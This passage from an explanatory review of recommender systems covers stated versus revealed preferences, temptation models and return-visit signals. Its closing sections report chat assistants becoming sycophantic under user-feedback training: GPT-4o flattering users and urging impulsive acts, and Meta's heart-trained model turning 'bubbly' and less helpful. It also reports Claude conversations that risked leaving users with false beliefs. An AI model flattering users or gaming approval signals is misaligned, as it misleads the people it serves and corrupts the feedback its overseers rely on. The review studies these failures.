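| Reader's view of own opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
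| Reader's score for the tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The large rise in the last row was bound to happen, because the researchers chose the tweets after seeing the scores. A real platform would have to predict how people would answer, and would make mistakes.

The stated-preference timeline was much less angry and partisan than the engagement timeline, though slightly more so than the chronological one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets in the stated-preference timeline, about the same as the 34% in the engagement timeline. People's feelings about their opponents after reading did not differ significantly between these two timelines.

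The hostility penalty cut attacks on the other side to 17% without lowering readers' scores. This was possible because people said they wanted about 11 of their 18 tweets, and the timeline had room for only ten. A platform that asked people to rate tweets from 1 to 100 would get fewer ties, so removing a hostile tweet would more often mean showing one the reader wanted less. The penalty also reflects the researchers' choice rather than that of the readers, who were willing to see attacks on their opponents.

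These results differ from those of the Facebook audit, in which News Feed favoured posts by people of the user's own race more than the user's ratings did. On Twitter, ranking by stated preference gave people more posts from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly deliberate. If so, a platform that shows people more of their own side has inferred their preferences correctly. Doing so still conflicts with other goals, such as exposing people to opposing views, and better inference would not remove that conflict.

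The timelines drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% of them leaned left.

### Answers that sound respectable

People may say in a survey that they want serious news because it sounds better than wanting gossip. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried two ways to reduce the pressure to give the better-sounding answer.

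First, they measured preferences without naming any category of content. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. The posts ranged from reliable news and science to conspiracy theories and partisan pages. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, based on how much similar content they wanted in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had not engaged with the high-quality sources any more.

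Of the 38 people who passed the initial checks, 34 had engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they gave at most one coin. This doesn't show that nine in ten young adults act against their own wishes, because participants could react to as many posts as they liked but had only ten coins. Someone who enjoyed all eight posts and saved their coins for the best ones would have shown a gap between reactions and coins without any inner conflict. The countdown, which applied only to the first task, may also have produced some of the difference.

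Second, the researchers interviewed 20 of the people with a gap and asked them to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Each participant chose a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative, described what an ideal feed would offer this person, then selected and ranked posts from a set of 15. Afterwards, participants compared their feed with the same posts ranked by the engagement each had received on Facebook.

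The feeds participants designed put more trustworthy sources at the top. These feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random selections did, so participants must have moved popular posts down or removed them. Eleven people mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a goal, while five mentioned entertainment. Most were more satisfied with their own feed than with the engagement ranking, but they had just spent time making their own, and the engagement ranking wasn't personalised.

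An imaginary reader may make it easier to be honest, but people may want others to read balanced news while preferring something else for themselves. One participant didn't want the reader to "be stuck in a preconception that they're the good guys". The participants' feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did, which Kim and colleagues take to suggest that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. But the Twitter users who rated tweets for themselves chose fewer from the other side. Kim and colleagues point out that their set of posts was politically mixed by design and that 30% of their participants were independents.

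Four participants produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one because they thought a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. A platform that asked these two to rate individual posts would infer that they liked unreliable news. If it asked them what they valued instead, it could use independent ratings of the sources to find posts that fit.

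Nobody went on to use the feeds, so the study can't show whether people would read the news they selected. The only behaviour it recorded was the minute of scrolling at the start.

The Twitter audit gives some evidence that people don't just give respectable answers. Participants said they wanted many tweets that attacked their political opponents, though someone trying to impress a researcher might have rejected them. But some people may not find it embarrassing to attack the other party, so this doesn't rule out dishonesty about other topics.

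### Wishes that people leave out

People can answer honestly and still leave out most of what matters to them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that lets users create their own feeds. A language model then searched 10,000 to 20,000 posts for those that fitted the description and ranked them.

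The researchers randomly split participants into two groups and had everyone produce a second description. A language model interviewed one group about the purpose of the feed, the topics it should cover and the qualities that made a post good or bad. The other group got written advice to consider the same things. Everyone then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, which appeared side by side in random order.

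In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. Written advice made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. The interview raised the share of posts that people liked from 50% to 56% and lowered the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post.

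The interviewer often helped by asking about details participants had taken for granted. One person wanted news about "my community" but hadn't said where that was until the interviewer asked. Another asked for live sports updates and got mostly soccer, but wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

Both feeds in this comparison came from stated preferences, so the 48% shows that an interview improves on a person's first attempt at a description, but not that people would prefer the result to an ordinary engagement-based feed. All the ratings came from a single session, with no record of what people would read or skip. Popowski and colleagues add that participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

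More detail sometimes made a feed worse. Many who preferred their first feed found the new one too narrow, and one called it "extremely repetitive". People sometimes answered questions they didn't care much about, and the system then ruled out posts they would have enjoyed. The researchers had tried to prevent this by asking how important each answer was, but concluded that three levels of importance were too few. Their system also scored each post separately, so it couldn't account for a wish for variety, which depends on the whole feed.

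The interviews may also have changed what people wanted. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. The two groups wrote their first descriptions under the same conditions, so their first feeds should have been equally good on average. But people who hadn't been interviewed had about 1.36 times the odds of giving a post from the first feed a higher rating. Popowski and colleagues think the interviews made people more demanding by prompting them to reflect.

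If that is right, the system partly creates the preference it satisfies. Designers who treat a person's considered judgement as their preference may see this as an improvement, because the person has now thought about it. But an interviewer with different suggestions might have led the same person to another judgement. Popowski and colleagues recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people revise their answers. This would help people who notice that a suggestion doesn't suit them.

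### Watching what they asked for

Stated preferences can also be aspirational. A person who wishes they were interested in economics may ask for lectures and then skip all of them. Checking this requires a record of what people watch after they say what they want. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected such a record on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos.

Compass is a browser extension in which people list topics they want to "See More" or "Avoid". As they browse, it sometimes asks whether a video fits one of these wishes. It also suggests new wishes, for instance after someone dislikes a video. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" wish. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" wish, it tries to get YouTube to recommend more matching videos, and inserts some itself if that fails.

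Eight people used Compass for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Seven others used a simpler version that let them list the same kinds of wishes on a settings page. This version adjusted the feed once for each new "See More" wish, then again only when people pressed a button.

| Measure | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted videos, share of feed | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Wanted videos, share of viewing time | 58.7% | 21.0% |
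| Unwanted videos, share of feed | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Unwanted videos, share of viewing time | 6.9% | 16.7% |

The differences for wanted videos are statistically significant, and those for unwanted videos are not. Compass users spent far more time on videos they had asked for, mainly because their feeds contained more of them. They also seem to have stayed with these videos for longer. If we treat the group averages as one typical user, the time spent on a wanted video, relative to any other video, was

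(58.7 / 49.3) / (41.3 / 50.7) ≈ 1.46

or 46% longer. The same calculation gives only 4% for the simpler version. If the wishes had been purely aspirational, people would have swiped past these videos, and the ratio would have been below 1. Wanted videos might simply have been longer, however, and eight people are too few for a precise estimate.

People may also have added wishes after watching videos that matched them. Barua and colleagues counted a video as wanted if it matched a wish on the person's list at the end of the session. If someone watched several guitar videos and then accepted a suggestion to see more, the earlier videos would also count as wanted. This probably explains only part of the result, because Compass users added just 18 of their 80 wishes directly from the feed. But people in both groups often wrote wishes in response to videos they had just seen.

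Many of the wishes were also for things that take no willpower to watch, such as football, comedy and video games. Others were for financial advice and psychology. Someone who watches the football clips they asked for may still skip the financial advice, so a better test of aspirational wishes would compare the two kinds of request.

The study provides even less evidence about temptation. Both versions of the software removed most videos that matched an "Avoid" wish before anyone saw them. The unwanted videos in the table are mostly borderline matches, counted by a looser standard than the software had applied. People therefore had little chance to give in to videos they had asked to avoid. The researchers could have tested whether people would give in by letting a small random share of these videos through.

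### Strategic answers

None of these four studies tested whether people misreport what they want in order to influence a system. Two gave participants no reason to misreport, because the Twitter users' answers didn't change their real feeds and Kim's participants designed feeds for imaginary people.

When answers do affect a person's feed, the wording of the question matters. The Twitter survey asked whether people wanted to see "tweets like" the one in front of them. Someone who enjoys a political joke but wants less politics can honestly answer no. A system that learns from likes gives this person a reason to hide their enjoyment, just as some listeners ignore "guilty pleasure" songs. Asking directly about future recommendations removes that reason, if the system does what people ask.

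If it doesn't, people may start to exaggerate. One Compass user expected to see all their chosen topics about equally often and was disappointed. Someone who wanted a fifth of their feed to be about music production couldn't tell Compass this, because it steps in only when matching videos fall below 6%. But they could replace the wish with four narrower ones, on synthesisers, mixing, drum machines and singing. Compass would then try to keep each above 6%, for a total of up to 24%. Anyone reading the list of wishes would mistake one strong interest for four modest ones.

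People also have a reason to misreport what they want when their answers train a shared model, even if the question is clear. A Twitter user who wanted everyone to see less of the opposing party could answer "no" to all its tweets, including the ones they liked. Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed this problem for people who rate chatbot answers.

Compass itself sends misleading signals to YouTube. To make the recommender show more videos about a topic, it searches for them, then plays and likes them in a background tab. It did this about 21 times per participant on average. Many TikTok users watch or like videos partly to influence their feeds, and Compass automates this. Compass gets a clearer record of what the person wants, but YouTube's records include videos nobody watched. If many people used such a tool, platforms would find it harder to learn from viewing time.

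### The effort of answering

Answering questions also takes time that people could spend on the feed. Participants in the Twitter audit were paid $10 for a survey of about half an hour on some 20 tweets. The survey had many questions about each tweet, and a platform would need only one, but people still can't rate everything they see. Participants in the feed interviews found the work easy, with an average frustration score of 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 20. But they had signed up for a paid task of about 40 minutes, and few people would do that just to improve a feed.

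A platform can reduce the effort by asking a few people and predicting everyone else's answers, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which counts engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. But any errors in the answers would carry over into the predictions, and the predictions would go out of date as people's wishes changed. One of Kim's participants, for example, expected people to feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others.

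Where a platform asks people what they want also seems to matter. Compass users refined their wishes 11.5 times each on average, while the seven people with the settings page made one refinement between them. One of the seven forgot that the software was there. Most Compass refinements marked a video as a good or bad example of a wish, which people did about once every 14 minutes. Both groups found their version equally easy to use, so the questions don't seem to have spoiled the browsing. But Barua and colleagues paid each participant $80, and ten days is too short to tell whether people would keep answering once the novelty wore off.

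## Film choices that mix value and temptation

People often choose something other than what they asked for, and DVD rental by post used to leave a record of this. Customers listed the films they wanted, the company sent them, and the customers decided at home which to watch first.

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied four months of film rentals in 2006 at Quickflix, an Australian company. The 4,474 customers in the data paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at a time for as long as they liked, and rented 101,545 films. The researchers paid volunteers to rate a sample of films on how much people feel they should watch them and how much they want to. They used these ratings, along with features such as genre and age, to estimate a "should minus want" score for every film in the catalogue.

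Customers kept "should" films longer. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers also studied 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" film, and 11.3% of the time when the second was.

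That difference is small, though many customers had probably watched the first film before the second arrived, so they couldn't reverse the order. The scores also describe films in general, and a keen military historian may really want to watch *Kokoda Frontline*. Someone might also sensibly keep a serious film at home until they are in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the gap in holding times shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests they were correcting a mistake. But customers could equally have been learning how rarely they are in the mood for serious films. When the researchers asked 121 people why they had returned such films out of order, 64.5% said the "want" film was more appealing at the time and 31.4% said they were saving the other one.

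The volunteers' "should" and "want" scores for 500 films had only a weak negative correlation (−0.22), so some films score well on both. A recommender that measured the two qualities separately could look for those films.

### Enrichment, temptation and the alternative

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each film two numbers for each user. Enrichment, u, is the value the user gets from watching the film, and temptation, v, is its immediate pull. The paper treats enrichment as the user's preference, but leaves open whether that means long-term benefit or what the user would say they want. Its model describes which item people choose, while the two-self model of overlong sessions describes how long they stay.

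The user also has an outside option, which is whatever they could do instead of using the platform. One of the three researchers once rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

choice score = λ × u + (1 − λ) × v

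where λ is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. After watching, the user gives a rating that depends on a similar score with a different weight. The key assumption is that this second weight is larger, because people reflect more when they rate a film than when they pick one. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for choices and 0.8 for ratings.

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score | Rating score |
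|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Reality show | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Scrolling on a phone (outside option) | 1 | 7 | 4.6 | Not rated |

If a platform recommends only the documentary, which has the highest enrichment and rating, the user picks their phone instead and gets a value of 1. If the platform follows past choices, it recommends the reality show, and the user gets 3. The drama is the best recommendation because it is tempting enough for the user to choose it over the phone, and it gives them 6. Offering all three does no better than offering the reality show alone, because the user will pick the reality show. In this model, an extra recommendation can therefore do harm, whereas a user who always chose the most valuable option could ignore it.

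### Separating the two numbers

Choices alone can't separate value from temptation. The documentary's choice score of 4.4 fits u = 8 and v = 2, but it also fits u = 2 and v = 6. The rating adds a second equation:

0.4u + 0.6v = 4.4

0.8u + 0.2v = 6.8

Tripling the second equation and subtracting the first gives 2u = 16, so u = 8 and v = 2. If ratings had the same weight as choices, the second equation would repeat the first, and no number of ratings would separate u from v. When the weights are close but not equal, the estimates are more sensitive to error. An error of 0.5 in the rating score shifts the estimate of u by 0.75 when the rating weight is 0.8, and by 3 when it is 0.5.

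The platform also relies on the assumption about which weight is larger to identify which number measures enrichment and which measures temptation. If users actually weighed temptation more heavily when rating than when choosing, the model would fit their data just as well with the two labels swapped, and the platform would maximise temptation while believing it was maximising enrichment. The assumption is plausible for someone who writes a review the next day, but less plausible for someone who taps a star as the credits roll. One way to check it would be to survey people about how automatic they consider each action, using surveys like those Agan and colleagues used.

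The platform also has to know the size of the weights. If it wrongly believed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, it would read the documentary's rating as u = 6.8 and infer that v = 2.8. These values would also fit both scores perfectly. Data on many users and films provide more evidence about the weights, because the method assumes that a few numbers describe each user's tastes and each film's qualities. Anwar and colleagues use simulations to test whether this evidence is enough to identify the true weights, but they don't prove that it is.

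### One round at a time

A platform doesn't know exactly what else a user could be doing. Suppose the alternative is scrolling on some evenings and a dull in-flight magazine on others, with u = 1 and v = 2. The magazine's choice score is only 1.6, so the documentary beats it. If scrolling is available a share p of the time, recommending the documentary is worth

8 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 8 − 7p

on average, while the drama is always worth 6. The documentary is the better recommendation if the user could be scrolling less than 2/7 of the time, or about 29%.

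Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all these values and probabilities should repeat this calculation each round and recommend the item with the highest average enrichment, counting the rounds in which the user does something else. They call this rule "locally greedy" because it ignores later rounds. The platform gains nothing by saving a good film for later, even though a film is no longer available once watched, because a film that the user turns down can be offered again. The proof shows that, in any plan that starts with a different film, moving the greedy choice forward never lowers the total.

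The argument holds only if the alternatives are equally likely in every round. If a platform knew a user would be on a long flight tomorrow, it could do better by saving the documentary until then.

A platform that follows the greedy rule will sometimes lose viewers. For a student whose alternative is revising for an exam, with u = 9 and v = 1, revision has a choice score of 4.2. All three programmes score higher but are worth less, so the platform should recommend nothing or something the student will ignore. A company that earns money from viewing has little reason to do this. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose between their recommender and an ordinary one at the start, when temptation has less influence on the decision.

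### Estimating and testing the model

The estimator uses records of what the platform offered, what each user chose and how they rated it. It adjusts its estimates about users and films to reduce two errors at once. The first is the difference between predicted and actual ratings. The second occurs when a film the user passed over has a higher predicted choice score than the one they picked.

The platform can see that someone left, but not what they left to do. The method therefore assumes that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, and estimates its mean and spread from how often people leave. A short survey supplies the average enrichment of those options. The value of recommending a film is then

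P(user picks it) × u + P(user leaves) × average enrichment outside

This formula assumes that an alternative's appeal is unrelated to how good it is for the user, which can lead to a bad recommendation. Suppose our user's alternative is equally likely to be scrolling (choice score 4.6, worth 1) or revision (choice score 4.2, worth 9). The average outside value is 5, and the user picks the documentary half the time, so the formula gives it 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 and ranks it above the drama. But the user picks the documentary only when the alternative is revision, and otherwise scrolls, so recommending it is actually worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The user would have been better off with the drama, at 6, or with no recommendation, at 5.

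Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options. They compared their algorithm with four others, which ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or past choices. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm recommended 15 items a round for 50 rounds. Their algorithm gave users the most enrichment in every scenario they report, both when it was given the true values and when it had to estimate them.

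Among the other four methods, ranking by choices or pure temptation surprisingly beat ranking by ratings or pure enrichment when the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives. The first two methods gave users mediocre items but kept them on the platform and away from something worse. When the alternatives were more enriching, ranking by ratings or choices harmed users by drawing them away from those alternatives.

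These simulated users follow the model exactly, so the algorithm was bound to do well with full information. The runs with estimated values are a better test, but they only show whether the estimator works when the model is right.

The researchers also used data from MovieLens, a research website where people rate films they have watched elsewhere. Its 32 million ratings don't show which films people were choosing from, so the researchers had to make up those options. They counted 25 ratings from each sampled user as choices, generated the lists that a ratings-based recommender might have offered, and treated films outside their sample as outside options. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They fitted the model to this data, took the fitted values as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their algorithm again beat both recommenders based on ratings and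 those based on choices.

This doesn't show that real people would get more from the algorithm, because the temptation values came from the model and nobody chose a film. The assumption about ratings also matters. If the true rating weight were 0.6, the documentary and the drama in our example would both have a rating score of 5.6, and the fitted model would assign them equal value even though one is worth 8 and the other 6.

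### Return visits as a second signal

Many platforms have few ratings, but all can record when people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer value from the timing of these visits. They assume that tempting content in a session makes people return soon or not at all, while the effect of useful content lasts longer.

In their model, a user's rate of visits at any moment is

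μ + the sum, over past visits, of a₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + a₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)

Here μ is a constant base rate and s is the time since the past visit. That visit triggers an average of a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through its usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The impulse effect decays at rate β₁ and the usefulness effect at the slower rate β₂. Statisticians call this model a Hawkes process and also use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks.

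This example compares a moreish session (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) with a useful one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4). It uses the decay rates from the paper's simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and measures time in days.

| Session | Extra visits per day, right afterwards | Extra visits per day, one day later | Total visits triggered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Useful | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

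The platform can tell the two sessions apart by the timing of visits, but not by their total number. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it can recover both sets of tastes if the two decay rates differ and if what it shows people is varied enough and doesn't depend on when they visited before. That last condition is hard for a real recommender to meet, because it learns from every visit.

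In simulations, the errors in the estimated tastes were very large when the decay rates were equal and fell quickly as the rates moved apart. Recommending by estimated usefulness gave the simulated user the highest possible value per session. Recommending by a mixture of both tastes, which stood in for engagement, gave about half as much, even when the two tastes were only slightly opposed.

The simulation of different decay rates used 1,024 histories of 1,000 visits each, all for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data. A platform could pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests, but it would then have to identify which users are similar.

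A more basic problem is that the mathematics only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption. Habit can be slow too, as the lasting effect of the bonus in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone experiment suggests. If someone opens an app every morning out of habit, the model will count those visits as evidence that its content is useful. Agarwal and colleagues assume there is no long-term addiction, though they accept that people may keep returning when their goals aren't being met. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together on average, and they expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement is, even if the model is only roughly right.

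Return visits can also understate value. Someone who finds a good repair guide and fixes their tap has no reason to come back.

Maximising return visits is different from using them to infer value. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making every session as moreish as possible. But they also note that, if the aim is total value over time, an item that is both useful and moreish can be better than the most useful one because it brings people back, which is similar to why the drama beats the documentary.

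### One guess before watching

People rate only films they have watched, so a platform gets few ratings of films that are valuable but not tempting. Data on return visits doesn't fill this gap. The platform could instead ask people how much they expect to like a film.

In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how accurately people guess their own film ratings. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the MovieLens homepage showed members a film title and asked whether they had seen it. If they hadn't, it asked how they thought they would rate it, from half a star to five stars. Members made 26,020 guesses. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, they rated the film at least a day after guessing. The typical gap was 58 days.

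The researchers compared each guess with predictions from MovieLens and from two recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One, matrix factorisation, represents each member's tastes and each film's traits as short lists of numbers. The other predicts a rating from the member's ratings of similar films. A fourth predictor combined all the machine predictions with other facts about the member and the film, such as the film's age and genre.

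| Predictor | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All machine information combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A single guess therefore predicted the later rating better than all the machine information together. Adding the guess to the machine information reduced the mean squared error by 26%. Asking people how sure they were did little to improve the predictions.

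The last column shows how often each predictor put a member's films in the right order, using only the 77 members who later gave different ratings to at least two films. Members clearly beat MovieLens, but their lead over the other predictors was not statistically significant. A recommender mainly needs to rank films, so the advantage of asking members may be smaller in practice than the correlations suggest.

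Members might have remembered their guess and repeated it as their rating. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month before guessing, typically about four years before. The guesses could not have influenced these old ratings and still had a correlation of 0.67 with them, though some of these members may have half-remembered the film. The two trained recommenders did slightly better here, at 0.70 and 0.73, probably because most of the films were well known and the members had rated many others.

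Only 2.1% of the guesses are in the main comparison, and they are not a random selection. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed at one star. The guesses still came out ahead when the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this, but reweighting can correct only for differences recorded in the data. The members were also film enthusiasts who had chosen to answer. Newer recommenders, such as those based on language models, might narrow the gap.

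In Anwar and colleagues' terms, a guess predicts the rating score, so it doesn't directly measure temptation. MovieLens doesn't show films, so its data can't reveal whether members passed over films they expected to love for something easier. A streaming service could find out by asking people to guess their ratings for a few films and recording which ones they chose. It would then have both scores needed to separate value from temptation, including a predicted rating for the films people turned down.

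Those guesses would be hard to collect, because MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts. The service also couldn't ask each person a few times and reuse the answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced a member's current guess with summaries of earlier ones, including those about similar films, they found no detectable improvement over the machine information alone.

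## Thumbs-up feedback in chat assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and their developers can train on the ratings. People often rate an answer before they have used it, whereas they usually rate a film after watching it. For example, someone who asks for help with a resignation letter can press thumbs-up as soon as they have read the draft, days before they find out how their manager reacts.

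*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. The interface did not let them change a rating later, even if the answer turned out to be wrong. For the 152 who had also written comments, the most common main reason for their latest comment was to contribute to AI development. Users with this motive were knowingly teaching the model, so their feedback may reflect what they thought it should learn as well as how useful the answer was to them.

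### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user "sycophancy".

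OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

A small example shows how such changes can cause trouble only in combination. Suppose the main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9, because people press thumbs-up more often when an answer flatters them. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, it moves the flattering answer up by

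0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.12

relative to the candid one, which still wins because it started 0.2 ahead. But if another change also favours the flattering answer by 0.12, the two together add 0.24 and the flattering answer wins. Tests of each change alone would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's account contains no such numbers. OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs signal and that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it only "believes" that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback likely amplified the shift, since feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the signal's effect directly.

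In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement during the rollback, OpenAI was less cautious and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Thumbs ratings may not have been the only such feedback. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-4o also learned from pairs of answers that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day.

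### Why the tests looked good

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage, so this one had much the same weakness as the training. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a test that counts them.

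OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company launched the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, describes a clearer warning. According to the article, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it because users came back more often in A/B tests. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, the company trusted users' immediate reactions over its testers' judgement.

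By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, block launches over behaviour problems even if A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early. These measures would help OpenAI catch a sycophantic model, but they don't change what OpenAI infers from a thumbs-up. OpenAI had promised such a change in its first statement, which said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

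### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta has published the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot. Training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions, but the weight on the predicted chance that a user would react to the answer with a heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

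In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1 than to the one that ignored them, and 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3. Users react to about one message in 1,000 with a heart, so the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Both versions scored lower on the company's measures of safety and helpfulness, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers trained the model too much this way, it learned to add "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

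Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with people coming back. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like chatting with an AI may both leave more hearts and return more often.

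Across ten earlier models, the heart predictor's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each model received from users. But the predictor gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the assistant refuses a request.

### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

The GPT-4o case involved one bad update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

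A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. If Claude agrees with a user that the government is plotting against them, for example, the potential for false beliefs is severe. If someone regularly asks Claude to decide whether they are a good person, the potential for distorted value judgements is moderate.

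The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger version rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary.

| Effect on the user | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
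| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against own values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

More conversations showed signs of regretted actions than had severe potential for them, because the researchers also checked conversations with moderate potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

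These rates are approximate. On a four-level scale, the automatic ratings fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but this measure treats "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they would miss any harm the user never mentioned in it.

They then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

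| Conversation | Share of thumbs-ups compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, for any of the three effects | Higher |
| User seems to have adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User seems to have made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Lower |
| User seems to have acted against their own values | Lower |

Anthropic describes this as a pattern that reverses once people act on what Claude told them, but its researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time. The low ratings in the last two rows also result partly from how the conversations were classified. One sign that someone had acted against their values was a statement of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and a person who writes that is likely to press thumbs-down.

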